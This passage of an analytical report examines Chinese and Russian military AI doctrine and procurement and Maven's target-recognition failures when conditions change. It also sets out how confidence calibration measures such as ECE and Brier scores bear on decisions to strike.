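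Takagi argues that the PLA knows AI's risks and is betting on it anyway. Its theorists understand that current systems are unreliable and that their reforms may overestimate the technology. They are proceeding because they expect AI to create new forms of war in which today's objections will matter less. Takagi sums up their outlook with a saying from the articles, that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them.

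In one article, a theorist suggests that many difficulties of conventional warfare may disappear the way London's manure problem did. Early in the twentieth century the city had 300,000 horses, and their manure was a serious problem until cars replaced carriages. Other theorists argue that enough data and a large enough model can produce abilities that smaller systems lack, and cite ChatGPT as proof.

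The point about scale has held up, since language models have improved enormously since 2023. The analogy is weaker, because if theorists can dismiss any failure as a problem of the old kind of war, no test result will count against their theory. Some of the problems they list will also remain if the form of war changes. An enemy will still try to deceive sensors, however intelligent the system that reads them, because the more a force relies on its sensors, the more an enemy gains by deceiving them.

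Takagi finds historical support for both sides. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet claimed that bombing alone could win wars, but no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and better anti-aircraft guns. In the same decade, German officers built a theory around the tank while it was still immature, and the theory helped them defeat France in 1940. Takagi does not claim to know which example the PLA will resemble.

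German tanks had to work before the army could use them as planned, so the German example does not show that theory can do without testing. Takagi makes a good case that the PLA is not naive about AI, but the PLA could understand the risk and still be wrong to bet on the technology.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement records show more directly than theory does what the PLA wants. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keywords and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with the model, then reviewed by hand a large subset on command, intelligence and targeting, consulting the Chinese originals as they did so.

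The requests cover almost every step from finding a target to assessing the damage. The PLA asked for software to recognise ships and submarines, combine data from different sensors, predict political events and generate deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think decision-support systems particularly appeal to the PLA because it sees weaknesses in its officer corps. If so, the PLA would have to rely on officers whose judgement it doubts to notice when the software was wrong.

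Some PLA procurement requests include numerical reliability requirements, which the American and NATO texts lack. For certain surveillance cameras, the PLA wanted fewer than one "erroneous capture" in ten million and up to 97 per cent accuracy in recognising a face turned 60 degrees to the side. These figures are a buyer's specifications, not test results, and it is easier for a camera to recognise a face at the gate of a base than for a missile to find a ship at sea.

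Many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. Hegseth's projects have a similar pace, but they are not quite comparable because most of the Chinese contracts were small and probably paid for prototypes. Buying prototypes quickly can be a cautious way to learn, provided that somebody tests them and rejects the bad ones.

Nobody outside the PLA can tell whether this happened. Probasco and colleagues had no information on the quality or performance of the resulting systems, or on whether the PLA adopted them. Their sample excludes classified purchases and includes no major weapon systems. The documents are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the study's interpretation. The study is still valuable because it shows the PLA spending money on intelligentization as well as writing about it.

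### Russia's promises and secret plans

Russia's public ambitions have become more practical since 2017, when Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. In its 2019 national AI strategy, updated in 2024, the government names the United States and China as the leaders. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, it concentrates on applying AI, including models that others have developed.

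The texts that matter most for the armed forces are secret. In July 2022 Russia adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, says the concept appears to be classified and cites a Russian diplomat's speech at the United Nations as the source for it. Puranen and Kukkola attribute the concept to the Defence Ministry, while Zysk attributes it to the government. Outsiders therefore know its date and general subject, but not whether it requires any particular standard of testing.

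The State Armament Programme, a ten-year plan for re-equipping the forces, is classified too. In 2021 officials declared AI one of the priorities of the next programme, and in June 2025 Putin ordered that it be built around advanced technologies, particularly AI.

Civilian rules do not fill the gap that these secret texts leave. Russia's 2021 AI code of ethics is a set of recommendations that covers only civilian use. A draft law that the authorities released for discussion in March 2026 would regulate AI according to risk but explicitly exempts defence and security.

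Andrei Belousov, Russia's defence minister, has made the most specific public promises. In December 2025 he told a ministry meeting that AI would improve military operations and help commanders at all levels make decisions, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). He added that deliveries of drones with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation had begun that year and would grow "exponentially" in 2026. At a meeting with military journalists in June 2026 he again called AI a priority and said the forces were adding data to a system for use by all unmanned systems, as Sputnik's Chinese service reported.

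Belousov also said in June that the Unmanned Systems Forces, Russia's new drone branch, were three times as effective as conventional units, according to Sputnik's *Russian Unmanned Systems Troops More Effective Than Conventional Units* (2026). This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing whether he was comparing targets destroyed, losses or costs. It also does not isolate the effect of AI. The branch's deputy head, Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, has said that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions, but people still control most of them. Delivery figures, like Hegseth's usage figures, do not measure reliability.

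Some writers in Russian military journals go further, estimating that AI could make weapon systems five to fifteen times as effective. The range is so wide that the estimate looks more like a hope than a measurement. Industry's record is also mixed. Kronshtadt, a maker of large drones, advertised gradual progress towards autonomy and showed a new automated operator's workstation in Dubai in 2021, but CSIS treats the company as a warning about ambitious claims that are not matched by production or proven in battle.

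### Automated command and what works at the front

Russia's longest-running promise is an automated command system that would link sensors, headquarters and weapons to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. The Defence Ministry has worked towards this system since the early 2000s. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* compares the plan with what soldiers use, drawing on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels.

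In the official design, AI would forecast how a battle might develop, including the pace of an advance and the likely losses. It would then help produce alternative plans for both sides, and a commander would choose among them. Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian theorists generally give AI a supporting role in command, whereas Chinese authors often expect humans and machines to form a "hybrid intelligence".

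After two decades, Russia's defence ministry has a large body of technical standards and a common operating system, Astra Linux, but no complete command system for front-line units. An earlier attempt, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, was used in an exercise in 2016 and reached production by 2018. In the field, its data links were unreliable and it resisted jamming poorly. CSIS blames organisation more than technology. State institutes that are good at designing missiles struggle with software, and officials still rely on paper questionnaires for much of their information about what users need. Belousov announced a successor, Svod, in August 2025, with field trials planned for that autumn.

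Russian troops in Ukraine could not wait for this, so they used AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, and shared live drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. In early 2025, a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware spread among soldiers. The Russian authorities had banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it.

The most successful replacement, Glaz/Groza, is much narrower than the official plan. A drone operator places a crosshair on a target, and the Glaz software works out the target's coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a colleague's tablet. Groza, running on that tablet, uses stored firing tables to calculate the range and elevation for the gun. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza updates the calculation. CSIS says this has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes.

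Little in that sequence requires AI, since a person recognises the target and the rest is largely geometry and ballistics. The operator also sees each error at once, whereas a commander relying on a forecast of a whole campaign does not. Russia's experience therefore supports quickly fielding simple tools whose errors are visible, but only weakly supports rushing AI into high-level command.

Russian specialists acknowledge much of this. In early 2025 military scholars wrote that the ministry still had no full system for managing drones and put Russia one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. Russian assessments also rate the military's AI for images and sound at technology readiness levels 6 to 9, but its AI for text at only 1 to 3. The low rating for text matters because commanders and staff spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time on documents. The high ratings for images and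 sound deserve some scepticism because a model can reach a high readiness level and still fail on unfamiliar inputs, as Browne and Bailey argued.

### Admitting limits and acting cautiously

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed benefit | A chance to overtake American military power through better and faster decisions | More effective operations and a narrower gap with NATO |
| Role of humans | Theorists expect commanders to set goals while machines do more of the fighting | Commanders keep the final decision in plans for automated command |
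| Reliability required | No public standard for intelligentized warfare | No public standard; the 2022 concept appears to be classified |
| Proof demanded | None in public; engineers ask for testing standards | None in public; officials point to deliveries and use in battle |

The main difference from the American and NATO texts is in the last two rows. Directive 3000.09 and NATO's principles at least state publicly what kind of testing is expected, so outsiders can criticise a force that falls short. China and Russia may have equally strict secret rules, but the public record gives no reason to assume so.

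There is little evidence that a force whose experts openly discuss AI's failures is slower to use it. At least one of the experts Bresnick cites explicitly urges caution, but as a group they still favour developing the technology because they see it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. Most also believe that the United States is ahead. The same Chinese and Russian authors often think both that AI is unreliable and that their country is behind, which gives them reasons both to wait and to hurry.

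Russia shows the clearest gap between stated caution and practice. Its diplomats have called the loss of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons inadmissible, though they oppose any binding treaty and argue that such weapons could make fewer mistakes than frightened or angry soldiers. Yet CSIS judges that Russia has probably used the V2U in combat as a fully autonomous weapon and has continued to develop and deploy it despite civilian casualties. U.S. policy is not fully consistent either, because Hegseth's memorandum is in tension with the directive.

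Frank articles are therefore a poor guide to how carefully a force will behave. A record of weapons the force delayed or rejected after failed trials would be much better evidence, but neither China nor Russia appears to publish one.

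## Target recognition when conditions change

The Pentagon's drone swarms, the PLA's plan to strike the vital points of an enemy's network and Russia's self-guided munitions all need software that can recognise a target. This software works in steps, and a change in terrain, weather, viewing angle, sensor or enemy equipment can disrupt any of them. Published measurements show that such changes can greatly reduce performance, though the best-known military figures are old.

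### From image to detection

The launcher detector described earlier takes in an image as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. A neural network turns these numbers into features, which are patterns that help distinguish one object from another. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into shapes such as a row of wheels or a long tube. Training produces the features without anyone writing them by hand. The software adjusts its internal settings until the features separate launchers from everything else in the training pictures.

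The network then calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each place where a launcher might be. If the score exceeds a threshold that the developer or operator has set, say 0.6, the software draws a box there, called a detection. Objects that score below the threshold never appear on the operator's screen.

Darkness, fog and distance degrade the image. From high altitude, a launcher may cover so few pixels that its wheels can't be seen. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a history of Maven, told The Wire China that a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with only one camera.

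Other changes leave the picture sharp but make the learned features misleading. A launcher whose wheels are visible from the side may look like a plain rectangle from directly above. Its crew may add armour, or the fighting may move from desert to jungle. A new sensor changes even more, because an infrared camera records heat and a radar records reflected radio waves. A network trained on daylight photographs generally needs retraining before it can use either.

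When conditions change, scores shift relative to the threshold. Suppose that nine out of ten launchers score above the threshold of 0.6 in the desert, but only three do in snow. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.3 and perhaps recover four more, but the software would then also draw boxes around rocks and lorries that score 0.4. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates this remedy for road vehicles, with a separate threshold for each kind of weather and a count of the extra false alarms. No threshold can help if the launcher's shape is missing from the image. Scores can also rise in unfamiliar conditions, so the software may give a wrong identification a high score.

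With video, the software must also combine detections from separate frames. Maven's first algorithms in Somalia judged each frame by itself, so the boxes marking detected objects flickered on and off and analysts quickly stopped using them, as Manson recounts in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Combining frames reduces misses, but the gain is limited because misses in successive frames are rarely independent. If they were independent, a detector that misses a launcher in 40 per cent of frames would miss it in five consecutive frames only about 1 per cent of the time (0.4⁵).

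### The robustness gap

A detector's robustness gap is its accuracy in tested conditions minus its accuracy in new ones. If the launcher detector finds 90 per cent of launchers in desert and 50 per cent in forest, the gap is 40 percentage points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) calculates the same difference for drone-detection software at ten levels of fog, which can show whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply at a certain density.

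A detector can perform equally well in all conditions and still be poor, for example if it finds only 20 per cent of launchers in each. Researchers usually report average precision, which summarises the balance between misses and false alarms across all thresholds. A unit in the field uses one threshold, and average precision does not directly show how many launchers the software will miss at that setting.

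### What the military figures show

The best-known figures on Maven date from 2024. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent in falling snow. Soldiers managed 84 per cent. Maven's robustness gap for snow was therefore 30 points, or half its accuracy in near-perfect conditions.

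The comparison with soldiers is harder to interpret. Toh and Ayoub give no figure for soldiers in snow, who would presumably do worse too, and the percentages leave out false alarms. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team also found it hard to say whether the algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline. Software can also search far more ground. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. A detector that finds 60 per cent of the tanks in a whole province may be more useful than analysts who find 84 per cent of those in the small part they have time to examine.

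Maven lost at least as much accuracy from changes of theatre as from snow. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. By Manson's account, the algorithms eventually became good enough in desert conditions, but accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The software performed poorly in snow and on tanks, and it was no help in assessing battle damage because it could not detect when a tank had lost its turret.

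Manson's interviews and the review of her book rest on the same reporting, so they do not confirm one another. The military has not published the test data behind her figures, and "accuracy" may not mean the same thing in each theatre. The pattern is still believable, because engineers would expect it from software trained mostly on drone footage of the Middle East.

Toh and Ayoub report that in Air Force tests in 2021, a target recognition system correctly detected missile threats only 25 per cent of the time, because the footage was shot from a different angle than its training data.

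Newer evidence on Maven is more about speed than accuracy. CSIS writes that by all accounts the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. The platform is also separate from Maven's target recognition software, which supplies only some of its data. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in the exercises a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. This large saving in labour could have come from better displays and data links, without any change in how well the software recognises tanks.

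In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (November 2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced harm, and reported that civilian harm rose after its introduction. Recognition errors may not have caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes also affect casualties. But the increase counts against the claim that AI had already made targeting safer.

Computer vision has improved a great deal, so the figures of 60 and 30 per cent are not a reliable guide to Maven's accuracy today. The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones.

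### What civilian research adds

Civilian researchers publish more detail. Their detectors are not military ones, but many of them use similar neural networks on similar aerial pictures.

Recognition software that works well in one difficult condition may fail in another. *AegisBench* (2026) examines software that looks for missing people in aerial images. Three detectors lost at most 11 per cent of their recall, the share of people they find, in rain, but lost all of it in low light. A force that tested them only in rain would therefore have overestimated their robustness.

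Recognition also depends on the camera and its height. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that Cascade R-CNN, a standard detector, performed 50 per cent worse on VisDrone, a set of drone images, than on two well-known sets of ground-level photographs. The performance of another detector, Faster R-CNN, dropped by 30 per cent on an aerial set of tiny human figures. The aerial sets may also be harder for other reasons, so these drops may not be due to camera and height alone.

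A change in conditions can also alter which system performs best. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares detectors for two types of landmine in images from drones and ground robots. The detectors ranked differently on images like the training data than on images from different conditions, and larger models did not consistently handle the change better. An army that bought the detector with the highest score at its usual test range could therefore end up with one that performs poorly in the next war.

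Researchers still find it hard to tell which change caused a failure. Moving to a new country changes the buildings, vegetation, light and often the cameras all at once, and *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks cannot separate these causes. One large radar dataset, xView3, has no matching colour images, so researchers cannot use it to compare how the same scene looks to both sensors. This gap matters particularly for night fighting, because Maven can draw on infrared and radar sensors that work in darkness and cloud. The total loss of recall in *AegisBench* does not necessarily apply to those sensors, but each one needs its own tests.

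Real pictures of bad weather are scarce too. Foggy Driving, a road dataset, has 101 real images. If each image counted as an independent trial, a measured success rate of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre detector from a slightly better one.

Simulation makes it possible to test weather combinations that might take years to occur at a test range. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) uses a simulated aerial dataset with six training conditions, including snow, dust and fog, and 15 test sets that mix weather in increasingly complex ways. But simulated images differ from real ones, so moving a system from the simulator to the battlefield is itself a distribution shift.

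### Jamming and guidance on board the drone

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. Jammers work best at short range, so one near the target may cut the link in the last seconds of flight, when steering matters most. Jammers can also block satellite navigation.

One solution to jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot by fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect. Many drones in Ukraine now fly this way, but Manson says that planners do not expect it to work in a war over Taiwan. The other is to put a computer on the drone that can steer it without a link to the pilot. CSIS attributes Russia's move in this direction to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy losses of equipment. American start-ups have sent autonomous drones to Ukraine, but Toh and Ayoub report that these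 were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to foil with fairly basic jamming. A drone that its maker calls autonomous may therefore still depend on vulnerable signals.

"AI-guided" can describe drones that do very different jobs. In the easier one, a pilot selects a tank on the screen and the software locks onto it, comparing each new frame with the last and steering to keep the tank in the centre. The software looks for the patch of the picture that most resembles the one it was just following, so it doesn't need to recognise the target as a tank. Snow or an unfamiliar model of tank matters less because the target usually looks much the same from one moment to the next. The lock can still fail if smoke covers the tank or a similar vehicle passes in front of it.

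Target recognition is much harder for a drone that finds its own target, because it must search a whole landscape, where most objects are not targets, and identify each one from features it learned before the flight. All the changes that make Maven less accurate can affect the drone too, and it has a smaller computer and nobody to correct its mistakes.

If drones that use onboard guidance to lock onto a chosen target hit more often than drones with a jammed radio, the difference shows the value of steering through the jamming. It doesn't measure how well software can choose targets. A fair comparison would use similar targets and jamming, count every launch, and record strikes on wrong targets separately from misses. Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published such a comparison.

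Russia's V2U is the clearest case of a drone that chooses its own targets. CSIS bases its judgement that the drone can do this largely on Ukrainian technical analysis of intercepted V2Us, which lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power to run recognition software. The drones have also flown through jammed areas, chosen targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. This is good evidence that the V2U can attack by itself, though it comes mainly from Russia's enemy. It does not show how often the drone picks the right target, and the civilian casualties are a reason to doubt its accuracy. Russia's continued use of the drone is weak evidence that it is accurate, because a force that tolerates civilian deaths may find even an inaccurate weapon useful.

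American efforts have had trouble too. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition on American drones "has not been successful". Developers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on images of Chinese ships. The algorithms sometimes recognised the ships. Some of the trouble was organisational, because deliveries were late and the software was difficult to fit to different drones.

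Some American planners reportedly think a lower standard of target recognition would be acceptable at sea. If civilian ships had time to leave a marked area, software that could detect a ship without identifying it might be good enough. The argument has some force, because recognition is easier once civilians have left. But it assumes the civilian ships have left, and friendly vessels would still need protection.

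### Whether fast retraining closes the gap

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, thinks the main problem is that institutions have failed to adopt computer vision. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, calls the technology mature for detecting changes and for monitoring objects over wide areas. On this view, poor results in a new theatre are a reason to collect new data and retrain quickly.

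There is evidence that soldiers' feedback helps developers fix algorithms when conditions change. The 18th Airborne Corps, the American army unit that helped to develop the Maven Smart System, worked with its developers in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback. Probasco found that when soldiers noticed changing weather was degrading an algorithm, they consulted the developers, who soon improved it. The algorithm had still been working, though, so this was a smaller problem than a complete failure.

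Ukraine was a harder test. After the early failures, the Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and pressed their suppliers for better algorithms, sometimes overnight. Detection scores began to recover. By May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, including 267 on its busiest day, according to Kraus. This supports Hegseth's argument that a force learns fastest by using its tools. But 267 is the number of possible targets reported, and nobody has published how many were correct.

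The conditions were also unusually favourable. American forces were not themselves under attack, their satellites could watch the battlefield, and a column of tanks stuck on a road gave developers plenty of examples. Analysts checked the results before anyone fired. A drone out of contact with its base can't receive an overnight update, and an enemy who scatters and hides gives developers much less to learn from.

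Retraining also needs correct labels, including for objects that look like targets but aren't. Labels are expensive, and Manson says the agency where Pierson worked has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Pierson adds that secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the images they need, and that approval procedures prevent changes to a model while the enemy changes its equipment. These problems are worst for targeting, because an analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, whereas someone choosing a target may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two similar-looking Russian tanks.

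Faster approval would help, but testers would still have to check each retrained model in both the old and new conditions, because training a detector on snowy scenes can make it less accurate in the desert. Combat feedback is also more likely to reveal false detections than missed targets. Troops who attack a false target may discover the error, but if the software misses a launcher, the screen shows no detection for them to correct.

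Retraining cannot help in the hours before new data arrive. CSIS reports that the United States, with help from the Maven Smart System, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. At that pace, even an overnight update would come after the first thousand strikes, and a 90-day update cycle might take longer than the war. American forces had at least spent two decades collecting images in that region.

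A force can prepare by collecting images in peacetime. In 2023 the Americans began a large effort to photograph Chinese vessels and train algorithms to detect them, and they later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the software could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that its accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. Peacetime images also show ships in their normal paint, without smoke or battle damage, but China can change how its ships look once a war begins.

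## Confidence scores and calibration

A detector that misses launchers in snow does less harm if its confidence scores fall along with its accuracy, because the operator then has reason to doubt it. But the scores often fall too little. If a person or a weapon acts on detections above a set score, that threshold can then permit the mistakes it was meant to prevent.

### What a score means

The last layer of a recognition network typically produces a raw number for each possible label, such as "launcher" or "lorry". A standard formula turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1. The formula does not ensure that a detector is right nine times in ten when its score is 0.9, even though the scores look like probabilities. Testers can check this only by comparing the scores with known answers.

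A headquarters might use confidence scores to sort detections, hiding those below 0.6, sending a second drone to look at those between 0.6 and 0.9, and passing the rest to an officer who can approve a strike. In an autonomous weapon, the designers would put the threshold in the software, and nobody would see the score before the weapon fired. These rules save time, but they depend on a score meaning the same in battle as it did in testing.

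### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort detections into bins by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, N is the total number of detections, acc_b is the share of detections in the bin that were right and conf_b is their average score. Suppose the launcher detector makes 1,000 detections, which fall into two bins. One bin has 600 detections with an average score of 0.95, and 80 per cent of them are right. The other has 400 with an average score of 0.65, and 60 per cent are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so the scores are off by 11 percentage points on average.

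ECE does not show whether scores are too high or too low, so researchers often report the signed difference as well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that ECE also depends on how many bins the testers choose. Scores with a low ECE can still be useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that software would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every input the same score, equal to its overall success rate. An operator could not use that score to tell good detections from bad ones.

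The Brier score partly solves this problem. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the detection was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and a system does well only if its confidence scores are calibrated and informative.

### The Air Force test of 2021

The Air Force test described earlier, in which a target recognition program failed when the viewing angle changed, is also the best-known military case of miscalibration. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated his account. The experimental program first worked with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then had to find several missiles in data from a different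 sensor that looked almost straight down. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was about 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore about 65 percentage points. If every score was close to 0.9, the ECE was about 0.65 and the Brier score about 0.61. A program that gave every detection a score of 0.5 would have had a Brier score of 0.25.

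These figures come from one official's spoken remarks, with no count of the images or description of how confidence was measured. The program was experimental and is now at least five years old. The case shows how a military system can fail, but not how well current ones are calibrated.

### When a score justifies a strike

A commander who must decide whether to strike a possible launcher can make two mistakes. Let C_false be the harm from striking something else, C_miss the harm from leaving a real launcher alone, and p the probability that the target is real. The expected harm from striking is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected harm from holding fire is p × C_miss. Striking is the better choice only if the first is smaller than the second, which means:

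p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a miss, the confidence threshold for striking is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses the same formula, known as the Chow threshold, for deciding whether a language model should answer a question or abstain.

This simplified rule leaves out the option of looking again, and people will disagree about how to weigh civilian deaths against a launcher that survives. But any rule of this kind requires p to be a real probability.

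Suppose the Air Force program had given 100 detections scores just above 0.9. The rule would have permitted all 100 strikes, but at the true probability of 0.25, 75 of them would have been wrong. If a miss counts as one unit of harm and a wrong strike as nine, the wrong strikes would have caused 675 units, while holding fire every time would have caused 25. At the true probability, the rule would have permitted a strike only if a miss were more than three times as bad as a wrong strike.

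Scores can also be too low. If a detector is right 95 per cent of the time but its scores stay around 0.7, a commander who follows the rule will never strike, and real launchers will survive to fire.

### Rare targets

The earlier search for ten launchers among 10,000 vehicles showed that most alerts are false when targets are rare. Rarity also worsens calibration, even if the images are as clear as in testing. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, not ten, and the detector finds 90 per cent of them but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles. It produces 90 true alerts and 495 false ones, so about 15 per cent of its 585 alerts are right.

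If launchers made up half of the test set, about 95 per cent of the alerts in that set were correct. Testers who calibrated the scores on it would have told operators to expect roughly the same share in use, when only 15 per cent of the operators' alerts would be correct.

An analyst who knows roughly how common launchers are can correct for this with Bayes' rule. An alert is 18 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent), so it multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by 18, from 1:99 to about 1:5.5. In wartime, though, the force is often still trying to find out how many launchers are in a region.

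To reach the threshold of 0.9, the detector could raise only about ten false alarms for its 90 true detections, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Adding a second sensor with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 77 per cent of the vehicles that both sensors flagged would then be launchers, which would still fall short of the threshold.

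### Vision models when conditions change

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image-processing networks, some trained on satellite or aerial pictures and others on ordinary photographs. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to four sets of overhead images, at five levels of severity. On clean images the networks averaged 84 per cent accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34 per cent at the middle level of cloud and 15 per cent at the highest. Confidence fell much less, and at the highest level the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Motion blur did much less damage than cloud.

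The networks trained on overhead images became more overconfident than the general ones, with an average ECE of 0.40 against 0.24 at the middle level of cloud. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the overhead-trained networks' internal features change too little when the image degrades, so the scores barely move, but the evidence for this is only correlational. The networks that were best calibrated on clean images were not reliably the best under cloud, so a buyer could not have picked the right one from clear-weather tests.

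The result shows that training on overhead pictures does not prevent overconfidence. It does not give an error rate for any military detector, because these networks classified whole scenes instead of detecting vehicles, and the clouds were synthetic.

Evidence on newer designs is more encouraging. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs and that their ECE fell as image corruption increased, while older networks became more overconfident. The improvement came partly from two errors cancelling, because the recent networks started out underconfident and corruption generally raises confidence relative to accuracy. It also did not carry over to medical images, where the type of architecture mattered more than its age. A force would therefore have to measure calibration on data from its own sensors.

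### What language models state about their confidence

A language model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage if a user asks. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88 per cent, while 79 per cent of their answers were right.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The true probability came from American life tables. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true probability was 9.6 per cent. For 20 years, the models were underconfident, at 80.5 per cent against 92.0 per cent. If military questions follow the same pattern, stated confidence will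 be most inflated on the hardest ones, where staff most need a warning.

Better models are often better calibrated. In the life-table test, models that reason at length before answering had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 newer models. The two best had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as the human tester's 0.105, but there was only one tester, who had a minute per question. Five of the models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25 per cent confidence.

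Good calibration on quiz questions does not guarantee good calibration on open problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it forecast an average 61.7 per cent chance of success. It settled nine (10.3 per cent), which is impressive but far below the forecast. The expected calibration error was 0.513.

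The model's forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. It settled four of the 17 it rated at 75 per cent or more, but only five of the other 70. An intelligence officer could use similar scores to decide which reports to check first, but a strike rule with a threshold of 0.9 depends on the scores being accurate probabilities.

The list probably made the overconfidence look worse, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly tends to keep those it has overrated. Targeting software that passes on only its highest-scoring candidates likewise tends to pass on those it has overrated.

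Small models, which are easier to run on a unit's own hardware, can be much worse calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) gave nearly maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they were right. The problem may lie partly in how models report confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Steering the stated number towards the internal signal reduced the error. To do this, a force would need access to a model's internal workings, which companies that sell closed models do not normally give.

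### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to rescale the scores. In temperature scaling, engineers divide the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen so that the resulting scores fit a set of labelled examples. With two labels, a constant of 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75. No positive constant can bring that score below 0.5, so if the Air Force program was choosing between two labels, this method could not have lowered its scores to 0.25.

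Rescaling works well when new data resemble the examples it was fitted on. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), rescaling cut the ECE on one task from 0.188 to 0.033, but the same constant made the probabilities worse on other datasets. Lehmann and colleagues fitted their constant on clear images. On cloudy images, rescaling changed the average ECE of the networks trained on overhead pictures from 0.400 to 0.403. Hekler and colleagues found that rescaling could do harm when images were badly corrupted.

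A force could refit the constant in a new theatre. Lehmann and colleagues used only 400 examples per dataset, far fewer than retraining usually needs. But someone would have to establish what the object in each example really was, and conditions would have to stay roughly the same afterwards.

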